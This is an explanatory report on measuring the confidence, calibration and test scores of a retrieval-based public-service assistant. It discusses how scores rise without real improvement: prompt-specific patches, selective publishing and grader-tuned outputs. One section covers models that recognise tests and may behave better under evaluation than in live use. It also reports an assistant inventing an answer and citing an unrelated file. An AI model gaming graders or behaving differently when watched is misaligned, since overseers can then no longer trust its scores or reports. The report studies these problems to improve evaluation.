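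| Search similarity | How closely a passage matches the question | Nothing |
| Trained predictor | A separate model's estimate, learned from graded answers | The grader's verdict |

A language model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, and this definition doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

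Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, even when the model is equally confident in each token. If every token has a probability of 0.97, a ten-token answer gets 0.74 and a hundred-token answer gets 0.05. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a geometric mean per token, which is 0.97 for both. Paraphrases also lower the score by splitting the probability among different wordings. A model might give 0.4 to "two years", 0.3 to "24 months" and 0.2 to "at least two years", although all three state the same rule. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and adds up the probabilities within each group, here to 0.9.

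Token probabilities can come close to the probability of being right when the answer is a single letter, but advice on benefits rarely takes that form. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards preferred answers, and less well afterwards.

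The operator can measure agreement using only the model's answers, by asking the same question several times and comparing the results. Soudani and colleagues used ten answers per question. If eight of the ten give the two-year rule, agreement is 0.8, which is an estimate of how often the model would give that rule again. High agreement doesn't show that the rule is correct, because a model that learned the wrong rule in training can repeat it all ten times.

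The operator can also ask the model for a percentage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, point out that this works even with commercial models whose internal values are hidden from the operator, and that users can see the number. But the model generates "95%" as it generates any other text, so the figure need not match how often the model is right. In a variant called P(True), the operator asks the model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability of the token "True". Liu and colleagues compared seven methods, and P(True) matched accuracy worst on three of the four models.

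Similarity scores come from the search step and describe a passage, not the answer. Engineers sometimes rescale them to run from 0 to 1. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) does this by setting the lowest score in a reference set to 0 and the highest to 1. A score of 0.91 on such a scale means only that the passage is near the top of the range of scores.

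A trained predictor is the only one of the five built to estimate whether an answer is good, but its standard for "good" comes from its training labels. Geissler and colleagues trained one on the answering model's attention values, which reflect how much weight the model gives to each part of the prompt. They used labels from GPT-3.5, which classified answers by whether they were consistent. The predictor's output is therefore at best the probability that GPT-3.5 would label an answer consistent.

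All five measures can be high for a wrong answer. In the case of the tenant who was told that one year's residence is enough, last year's page closely matches the question, the model copies the rule from it with little variation in wording, ten repeated answers agree, and the model gives its confidence as 95%. A predictor trained on consistency with the retrieved text would also give the answer a high score.

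### Calibration and its measures

However a confidence number is produced, it becomes informative about accuracy once someone compares it with graded answers. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 confidence are right, for example. Kalai and colleagues recall the statistician Philip Dawid's comparison with a weather forecaster. At minimum, the forecaster's average predicted chance of rain should match the share of days with rain. Dawid's stricter requirement is that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast.

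Suppose benefits officers grade all 5,000 of the city's answers. On 80% of questions, the assistant's confidence is 0.95 and 95% of its answers are right. On the other 20%, perhaps the ones about exceptions, its confidence is 0.75 but only 30% of its answers are right. The mean confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91, as published. Accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, so the assistant gave 900 wrong answers, twice the 450 that a reader of the scorecard would expect.

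The most common summary of such mismatches is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and accₘ and confₘ are their accuracy and mean confidence. The city's first group contributes nothing. The second contributes 0.2 × |0.30 − 0.75| = 0.09, which is the total.

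The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the mean of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The score penalises both poor calibration and confidence that fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, used earlier to measure how well graders distinguish supported from unsupported sentences, here measures only how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

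Three assistants could publish the city's 0.91:

| Assistant | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The city's, with 0.95 or 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Constant: always 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Reversed: half at 0.99 (83% right), half at 0.83 (99% right) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The constant assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for spotting mistakes. An officer with time to check 1,000 of its answers might as well pick them at random, and would find about 90 of its 450 mistakes. The city's assistant is badly calibrated, but an officer who checked its 1,000 least confident answers would find 700 of its 900 mistakes. Most of the reversed assistant's mistakes are among its most confident answers.

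Without any grading, a mean confidence of 0.91 implies almost nothing about accuracy. It does mean that at most 18% of the answers can have a confidence of 0.5 or less, because a larger share would pull the mean below 0.91 even if every other answer were at 1. A sudden change in the mean is a sign that something in the system or its questions has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change is for better or worse.

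Mean confidence is more useful when an operator also grades a random sample of answers. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy on that sample can't exceed the expected calibration error (ECE) on the same answers, so a gap of 0.09 means the ECE is at least 0.09. A gap of zero doesn't show that an assistant is calibrated, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another, as it does in the reversed assistant. An operator can use mean confidence to estimate accuracy only after establishing calibration on similar answers, and the estimate doesn't show which answers are wrong.

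The city could detect its problem by grading 200 answers. About 40 would come from the 0.75 group, and if 12 of those were right, the 95% Wilson interval for that group's accuracy would be 18% to 45%, far below 75%. The city could then change that group's confidence from 0.75 to 0.30. The ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.08 without any change to the answers. The average confidence would fall to 0.82, so the scorecard would look worse even though the confidence scores were better calibrated.

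### What retrieved passages do to confidence

Retrieval should raise a model's confidence when it finds the answer and lower it when it finds nothing useful or something contradictory. Soudani and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 3,000 questions from each of three question sets. The models received no document, an irrelevant document, the right document, or ordinary search results. One of the study's measures roughly counts the different meanings among ten answers, so a lower number indicates more confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Mistral averaged 4.18 without a document and 1.08 with either the right document or an irrelevant one.

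The irrelevant text made the answers as uniform as the correct text did. The measure did not change significantly on questions where the irrelevant text left Mistral's answer unchanged, so the fall came from questions where it changed the answer. Some of the new answers may have been refusals, which would lower the measure because ten identical refusals count as perfect agreement. Refusals can't explain a result from Llama 2, whose average number of meanings fell from about 2.5 to 1.3 even when it gave the same wrong answer with and without retrieved passages.

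Both models are old, but Liu and colleagues found similar problems with stated confidence in four somewhat newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages and stated their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The average ECE over four question sets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and search method. It also varied with the prompt. Three prompts used with the same model and search method gave average ECEs of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.40.

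To find the cause, the researchers controlled the passages. They gave each model a correct passage, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be unhelpful or false. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with ranges that cover different positions of the correct passage, were:

| Added to the correct passage | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Two passages on the topic without the answer | 0.14–0.15 | 0.57–0.59 |
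| Two irrelevant passages | 0.16 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Two passages supporting a false answer | 0.45–0.53 | 0.43–0.60 |

In the two models examined most closely, average confidence stayed about the same when the false passages were added and rose when the unhelpful ones were added. An operator that tracked only the average would have seen no sign that the match between confidence and accuracy had collapsed. In one example, three passages named three different home planets for a character from *The Simpsons*. The model noted the conflict, picked a wrong planet and stated 80% confidence.

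Giving a model two false passages and one true one is a harsh test, and real search results rarely divide so clearly into true and false. But the city could create a milder version by leaving last year's residence rule in its index beside the current one. Repetition may matter as well, since government websites often repeat the same paragraph on several pages. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave Qwen3 8B and the larger commercial model GPT-5.2 a second copy of a passage already retrieved. Correctness changed little, but the gap between stated confidence and correctness shifted measurably.

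Retrieval can still improve calibration on average. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had an average ECE of 0.46 with keyword search and 0.54 without it. The harm came from poor passages, and training reduced it. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples in which it had to judge the passages before stating its confidence, its ECE in a test with mixed passages fell from 0.41 to 0.27. In the *Simpsons* example, its stated confidence fell from 80% to 10%. The training also lowered this model's accuracy by about five percentage points, although the other three models became slightly more accurate.

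Poor passages also affect whether a model answers at all. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each question's passages met that definition, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They also counted correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With retrieval, the share of questions on which the model abstained fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

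Fewer abstentions are welcome when the passages contain the answer, but the models also answered when the passages didn't contain it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the Google researchers behind the study, report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma, a smaller open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that extra text increases the model's confidence. That fits the results of Soudani and of Liu, but abstention counts alone can't establish it, since a model may also answer more often because the prompt now looks like a task with a solution. All these models date from 2024, and current ones may abstain more readily.

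### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace part of the problem to the tests that developers optimise for. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with hallucinations in it.

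Their remedy is to announce a confidence target *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 makes a mistake cost one point, and a target of 0.9 makes it cost nine. Many school examinations have used similar penalties to discourage guessing.

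The scoring rule determines whether the city's assistant gains from answering the 1,000 questions in its weak group. On plain accuracy it does, because they add 300 right answers to the 3,800 from the strong group. With a target of 0.5, however, answering everything scores 4,100 − 900 = 3,200 points, while abstaining on the weak group scores 3,800 − 200 = 3,600.

But an assistant that acted on its own confidence scores would still answer the weak group, because 0.75 is above 0.5. The penalty rewards abstention only if the confidence behind the decision is roughly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, which varies between applications and users. A benefits office could set a penalty more easily than the designers of a general benchmark, since it has some idea how much wrong advice harms a family.

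### Using confidence one answer at a time

Confidence is most useful for deciding whether to send an answer. The operator sets a threshold, and the assistant sends only answers with confidence above it. Otherwise, it refers the question to a person or replies "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions the assistant answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

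If the city sends only the answers with 0.95 confidence, coverage is 80% and risk is 5%. If it sends every answer, coverage is 100% and risk is 18%. The constant assistant has a risk of 9% at any coverage, so it is the better choice if the assistant must answer every question. The city's assistant has the lower risk as long as coverage stays below about 85%. Average confidence is 0.91 for both assistants, so it can't help the city choose between them.

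To lower the risk, officers would have to handle 1,000 of the 5,000 questions, including 300 that the assistant had answered correctly. Another 200 wrong answers would still go out with a confidence of 0.95. The threshold also has to be based on graded answers. A manager who assumed that 0.7 was safe would refer nothing, because every answer in the weak group has a confidence of 0.75.

Better signals can improve the curve. Joren and colleagues combined the model's own confidence with the label for sufficient context in a small statistical model that predicts wrong answers. Blocking every answer with insufficient context would have removed many correct ones, because large models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right, some from memory and some by luck. At a given coverage, the combination raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points at most, for Gemma on the HotpotQA question set.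 It added nothing for Gemma on the Musique set, where only 18.4% of the model's answers were right to begin with.

Soudani and colleagues similarly adjusted uncertainty according to whether the retrieved passage supported the answer. When they used the claim checker MiniCheck to test for support, the AUROC of the measure that counts meanings rose from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA. A system can also search again instead of abstaining. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers, but this is weak evidence that the approach works because it is the vendor's own account.

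### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Geissler and colleagues, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and Volkswagen, apply it to retrieved passages. Suppose the city collects 99 passages that officers have confirmed as correct sources for real questions, and records the search score of each. To keep 90% of correct passages in future, it sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.

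The guarantee requires the new correct passage to be exchangeable with the other 99, which means that all 100 were equally likely to come in any order. The new passage's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold only in the bottom ten, so it passes with a probability of 90%. This holds however the scores are distributed, even if they don't resemble probabilities.

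The guarantee means that 90% of correct passages will pass. It is easy to misread as meaning that 90% of the passages that pass are correct. If a search returned 100 correct and 900 incorrect passages, and 90 of the correct ones and 180 of the incorrect ones passed, the guarantee would hold, but only a third of the accepted passages would be correct. Geissler and colleagues write their formula with the second meaning, which their procedure doesn't support. A correct passage also doesn't ensure a correct answer.

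They tested a 90% target on 13 question sets, counting how often at least one of the ten highest-ranked passages for a question passed the threshold. The rate was 91.1% on Natural Questions, a large set of real Google queries, and most of the other sets were near or above the target. On two sets of financial questions it was 75.8% and 61.4%. The keyword search had often left the correct passage out of the top ten, so the correct passages used to set the threshold did not represent those needed for later questions.

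When the guarantee failed, filtering also made answers worse. Removing the passages that failed the threshold raised the share of answers judged consistent from 53.0% to 59.5% on one set of expert questions. On the two financial sets, it lowered the share from 59.7% to 49.5% and from 65.3% to 49.7%, because the filter discarded text that the model needed.

Any threshold the city takes from its graded answers depends on the same assumption, with or without a formal guarantee. Its 99 passages would be a poor guide if the city rewrote its guidance or changed its search method, or if residents began asking different questions. A count like Geissler and colleagues' would give some warning. If the share of questions with at least one accepted passage fell from 90% to 70%, for example, the city would know to collect new cases before trusting the old threshold.

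## How can scores rise without the system improving?

The city could raise its adversarial pass rate from 98% to 100% in an afternoon by adding four rules to the assistant, one for each prompt it failed. Each rule would return a refusal only for that exact prompt, so an attacker who changed a few words would succeed as often as before.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, all of which can affect a scorecard.

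### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In the regressional variant, the score equals the true quality plus random error. The highest score is likely to include some good luck, so the true quality tends to be lower than the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people may be better players on average, but the tallest applicant is probably not the best one.

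In the extremal variant, the score correlates with the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extreme. Among typical assistants, those with better-supported citations may well give better answers. But one system in Gao and colleagues' experiments got nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first two sentences of the top search result.

In the causal variant, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. The city's four rules would do this, but it can also happen by accident. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case in which informative answers tend to be longer, so an automatic scorer learns to reward length. Selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

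In the adversarial variant, a second party has different aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A vendor whose contract pays a bonus for a 98% pass rate has a similar incentive to raise the pass rate rather than improve the assistant.

### Why the score doesn't reveal intent

Most of the ways scores can rise without the system improving don't require dishonesty. Suppose an assistant passes 184 of 200 prompts on its first run. Engineers read the 16 failures, decide that 12 of the prompts are unrealistic, and remove them. The pass rate rises from 92% to 98% (184 of 188). Each removal may be defensible, since adversarial tests often contain bad prompts. But the engineers didn't read the 184 passes as critically. If they had found and removed the same share of unrealistic prompts there (75%),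 46 passes and 4 failures would remain, and the pass rate would still be 92%.

A team that wanted to mislead the public could remove the same 12 prompts. Other choices are just as ambiguous. Engineers look for a fault in the grader when a score is disappointing, but usually stop looking when it is good. A reader who sees only "98%" can't tell whether it came from deception, wishful checking or a single honest run, because the scorecard doesn't describe how the team reached the number.

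Campbell's law, which is closely related to Goodhart's law, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

### Training on the test

The crudest way to fit a system to a test is to write rules for individual prompts. If the first version of the assistant passed 170 of 200 prompts and engineers then wrote a rule for each of 26 failures, it would pass 196, but its pass rate on new attacks would stay at about 85%. Developers can also add failed prompts, or others like them, to the model's training data. The model may then learn to resist a whole type of attack, or it may only learn the style of the test.

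Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a model's score can rise from training on material similar to the test. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the site. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, an automatically graded test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models saw only limited benefits on other tasks.

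The site's operator, LMArena, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items without human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that such training would raise a model's position on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the city's 200 prompts are also a fixed set, so they are closer to ArenaHard than to the leaderboard.

### Publishing the best result

An operator can also raise a score by testing several times. Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 95%, and the operator tests it on ten fresh random sets of 200 prompts. Each result has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or 1.54 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the ten results should be about

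0.95 + 1.54 × 0.0154 = 0.974,

or 97.4%. An exact calculation gives 97.2%, because results this close to 100% don't quite follow a normal distribution. On a single set, this system would have less than a 3% chance of passing 196 prompts or more. With ten sets to choose from, the chance is about 24%. The city could therefore have published its 98% even if attacks on its assistant succeed two and a half times as often as the scorecard implies.

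Singh and colleagues found a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, where some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores vary by chance alone, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

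How much developers gain from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

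LMArena also points out, correctly, that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal quality. But a developer could still have published the higher one. The company's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after release, so a score that was high by chance moves back towards the model's true level. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The city's scorecard has no such correction, so its 98% will remain until someone runs another test.

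Willison's objection is different and doesn't depend on the size of the gain. He argues that letting developers hide their lower scores gives them an incentive to game the leaderboard and deprives the public of useful information about how well those developers are doing.

The published score may come from a different version of the product than the one people use. When Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because it seemed worse than lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to users. LMArena's policy, as updated in September 2025, limits the leaderboard to generally available models (LMArena, 2025). The city could make the same mistake if it tested its assistant with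 a strict filter, then relaxed the filter when residents complained about refusals. The 98% would then describe the earlier version, which residents no longer use.

### What the denominator leaves out

Suppose residents ask 1,000 questions. The assistant declines 300 of them and answers 665 of the other 700 correctly. The operator can truthfully report that 95% of the assistant's answers are correct, although only 66.5% of the questions got a correct answer. If an earlier version had answered every question and got 800 right, the reported accuracy would have risen from 80% to 95% while 135 fewer questions got a correct answer.

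The new version may still be better, because it gives 35 wrong answers instead of 200, but nobody can judge that from the 95% alone.

Declining more questions can improve all three of the city's scores. Many adversarial tests count a refusal as a pass. A declined question has no citations to score, so declining the questions with the weakest sources can raise the citation score. Average confidence rises if the assistant declines when its confidence is low. If it declined the questions in its 0.75 group, the average would rise from 0.91 to 0.95.

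Excluding items for technical reasons has a similar effect. If 40 of the city's 50 unsupported citations had dead links, and the city left those out because the grader had no page to read, its citation accuracy would rise from 95% to 99% (950 of 960).

### Easy claims and wrong sources

A system can improve its citation score by leaving out claims that are hard to support. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model on a laptop write cited summaries for 63 research questions, each based on a real paper whose reference list was used as the right sources. An entailment model judged whether the cited sources supported the claims. When software dropped claims that failed a separate check, the share of cited claims judged to be supported rose from 43.7% to 68.9%, but the share of the right sources that the summaries cited fell from 38.5% to 26.7%.

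In the main experiment, the model worked from either search results or the right papers, which Chaganti supplied. When it could read 1,500 characters of each source, support was 58.1% with the search results and 58.0% with the right papers. The support score did not reflect that, with the search results, nearly a third of the cited papers were not on the reference list and the summaries missed about 60% of the papers on that list. When the model could read only 400 characters of each source, support was higher with the search results (44.6%) than with the right papers (36.7%).

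A reference list is an imperfect standard because authors leave out relevant papers, and the result comes from one small model whose output no person graded. Still, the result matches the case of the tenant's outdated residence rule, which the wrong page fully supported.

The study also shows how much an operator could gain by choosing the grading rule after seeing the results. The entailment model gives each claim a probability of being supported, and Chaganti counted 0.5 or more as a pass. For the summaries that scored 58.1%, a cut-off of 0.3 would have given 67.4%, and 0.7 would have given 49.4%. Another grader gave the summaries based on the right papers 64.5%, compared with 58.0% from the first. The two graders' averages over all the claims were almost equal, so neither is more lenient overall, but an operator would gain by running both and reporting the higher score. The adversarial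 test has the same weakness, because the city could relabel partial disclosures as passes after reading the responses.

### Answers tuned to the grader

An operator can build the grader's criteria into the system. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately with a system that writes cited reports from a collection of ten million documents. An automatic grader checked whether the citations supported each sentence and whether the report contained facts that human assessors had listed in advance. The researchers removed draft sentences that failed the grader's own citation check, which raised citation support by a relative 18% to 20%. When they also gave the system the assessors' list of facts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures.

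They then entered versions of the system in public evaluations in 2025. In one with automatic grading, the citation check raised the support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and versions with the check scored almost the same. In a related evaluation, human judges found clear differences between versions, with scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The two evaluations used different tasks, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't measure the inflation exactly.

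Dietz and colleagues emphasise that this can happen without anyone intending to subvert the test. Developers may happen to use the same language model as the grader, or write similar instructions for it. Some of the gain may be real. When the researchers compared two reports themselves, one researcher found the citations in the tuned report more faithful, but the team disagreed about which report had more relevant facts.

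Agreement between graders and people may therefore not last once developers use the grader. Dietz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an automatic grader ranked systems much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means identical rankings). Among systems that had a similar grader built in, the correlation was 0.63.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes an extreme case, a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every question. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even though that benchmark corrects for answer length, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Anyone who read the responses would have noticed the problem at once, and the models that graded them are now old. The danger for the city is harder to notice, because an assistant that rewrites each sentence until a language model accepts the citation will produce text that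 looks normal.

### Rescaled confidence

The city could raise its average confidence with one line of code. Replacing each confidence number with its square root would turn 0.95 into 0.97 and 0.75 into 0.87, and raise the average from 0.91 to 0.95. The answers and their ranking by confidence would stay the same.

Recalibration would have lowered the city's average to 0.82. If buyers judge an operator by average confidence, it therefore has a reason not to recalibrate. It could also raise the average by switching from the model's stated confidence to token probabilities, or by trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest average. The scorecard doesn't define confidence, so neither change would contradict it.

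### When the model recognises the test

The model may also behave differently in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models to sort a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest commercial model from each developer did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied also distinguished test prompts from real ones internally.

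Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Li and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test shifted safety-related behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they write that they are being tested. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, concludes that recognising a test and acting on that recognition can diverge substantially. At least one outside evaluator has withheld an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

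A small effect could matter for a score as high as the city's. Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of the test prompts as a test, and withstands 99.5% of the prompts it recognises but only 92% of the rest. Its pass rate is 98% (0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.92). If it never mistakes a real attack for a test, it withstands only 92% of real attacks, even though nobody at the city did anything wrong. The score could also be too low. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences.

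### When optimising a metric is legitimate

In the regressional variant, a higher score still indicates a better system on average, but the improvement is smaller than it appears. This partly supports engineers who say, fairly, that raising scores is their job, as well as LMArena's defense of private testing: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." If half of the variance among ten versions' scores comes from real differences between them, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. If the ten scores come from one unchanged system, none of the lead reflects a real difference.

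El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a metric too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how likely very large gaps between the metric and the goal are. A grader that gives top marks to an irrelevant response creates such a gap, so an operator that tunes a system heavily to that grader's scores may end up with worse answers.

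One gain in Chaganti's study looks legitimate. Support rose from 44.6% to 58.1% when the model read 1,500 characters of each search result instead of 400, which gave it more evidence to write from. The summaries made slightly more cited claims than before (20.7 on average, up from 19.2), so the gain didn't come from removing claims, and they cited about the same share of the right sources. Support rose by a similar amount under the second grader, which had played no part in the system.

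A rise in the city's citation accuracy would be just as trustworthy if the definition and grader stayed the same, the answers covered as many questions and claims as before, and the final score came from questions the engineers hadn't used for tuning. A rise in the pass rate could be trustworthy for similar reasons. If all four failed prompts had exploited one missing access check, adding that check would also stop attacks nobody had listed, and the assistant should do better on new prompts that exploit the same gap.

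## Do good test scores carry over to live use?

The city's engineers choose the questions in a test, but residents choose the questions in live use. Suppose the engineers run an extra test of ordinary benefits questions, all of which the city's guidance can answer, and the assistant gets 95% right. Among residents' questions, however, 30% have no answer in the guidance, perhaps because they concern a neighbouring city's scheme. The assistant should decline those, but does so only 40% of the time. Its success rate in live use is

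0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785,

or 78.5%, although the assistant is exactly the one that the engineers tested. Of every 1,000 live questions, 215 go wrong, and 180 of those are of a type that the test left out.

### Why test questions are usually answerable

Writing test questions by hand is slow, so engineers often have a language model write them from the system's own documents. Dandapani and colleagues did this for one part of their audit of the World Bank document assistant. A language model wrote five questions about each of 200 documents, and automatic filters kept 189 of the roughly 1,000 questions. To be kept, a question had to make sense to someone who hadn't seen the document, ask for a single fact, and have an answer that appeared in the document.

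The filters make grading fairer because each remaining question has one clear reference answer, but they also remove much of what makes live questions hard. For example, a resident might type "how long does it last?" without naming a benefit, or ask about rent and childcare in the same sentence and need two facts in reply.

An operator that knows its system's success rate on each type of question can estimate the live success rate by multiplying each rate by that type's share of live questions and adding the results, as in the calculation above. To estimate the shares, the city's officers could read a random sample of 200 questions from its logs. If 60 had no answer in the guidance, the 95% Wilson interval for that share would be 24% to 37%. The live success rate would then be about 75% to 82%, if the 95% and 40% success rates were exact.

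This adjustment can't correct for differences between test questions and real questions of the same type. If residents word answerable questions more vaguely than those in the test, 95% is too high for those questions too. The city would have to grade answers to real questions to find out.

### An audit of a World Bank document assistant

The audit covered hostile requests, questions outside the documents, factual accuracy and false premises. Dandapani and colleagues gave each prompt to both the Apertus assistant and its GPT-5 version with the same search setup, so differences between the two come mainly from the models.

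The evaluation is described as independent, but UNICC runs the assistant, and EPFL co-published the technical report on Apertus. This conflict of interest is less worrying because most of the results are unflattering. The evaluation took place before public release, so it has no live results to compare with the test scores.

The auditors used two sets of questions to test whether the assistant declined when it couldn't answer from the documents. The 496 borderline questions were about World Bank subjects but asked for facts that the collection didn't contain. A language model wrote them around invented claims, and three different search models then scanned the whole collection to check that no passage answered them. The 200 off-topic questions came from a public trivia set.

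| Questions | Apertus declined | GPT-5 declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borderline | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Off-topic | 35.0% | 86.5% |

When Apertus was asked to name a character in the British sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*, it wrote that the documents didn't mention the name, then made one up. Another question was about a livestock project in Nigeria that the documents didn't describe. Apertus described a different project and cited a file. This second mistake is more serious because a reader who opens the file will find a genuine World Bank document. A grader that checks only whether sources support the attached claims might pass the citation.

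These rates are approximate. A person agreed with the automatic grader on 70 of 80 responses. The person also judged that 2 of 30 sampled borderline questions did have an answer in their source document. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain the gap of about 50 percentage points between the models.

A test made only of answerable questions would have missed most of this gap. On the single-fact questions, Apertus got 69.0% right and GPT-5 84.7%. If 30% of live questions were like the borderline ones, Apertus's success rate would fall to about 55% and GPT-5's to about 81%, widening the gap from 16 points to 26. Apertus wrongly declined only 4.5% of single-fact questions, but rarely declining is a weakness when users ask about something the documents don't cover.

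Even among answerable questions, results on one type may not predict results on another. The auditors also wrote 136 questions that mostly required combining several passages. GPT-5 scored 85.7% on these, about the same as on single-fact questions, but Apertus fell to 58.5%, widening the gap between them from 15.7 points to 27.2. Answer similarity scores did not show this gap, because the two models were within 1.4 points of each other on both sets. In one answer about a hotel in South Sudan, Apertus listed two loans of up to $3.75 million each but gave the total as $3.75 million. An operator that tested only single-fact questions would have predicted GPT-5's result on the harder questions well but overestimated Apertus's by about ten points.

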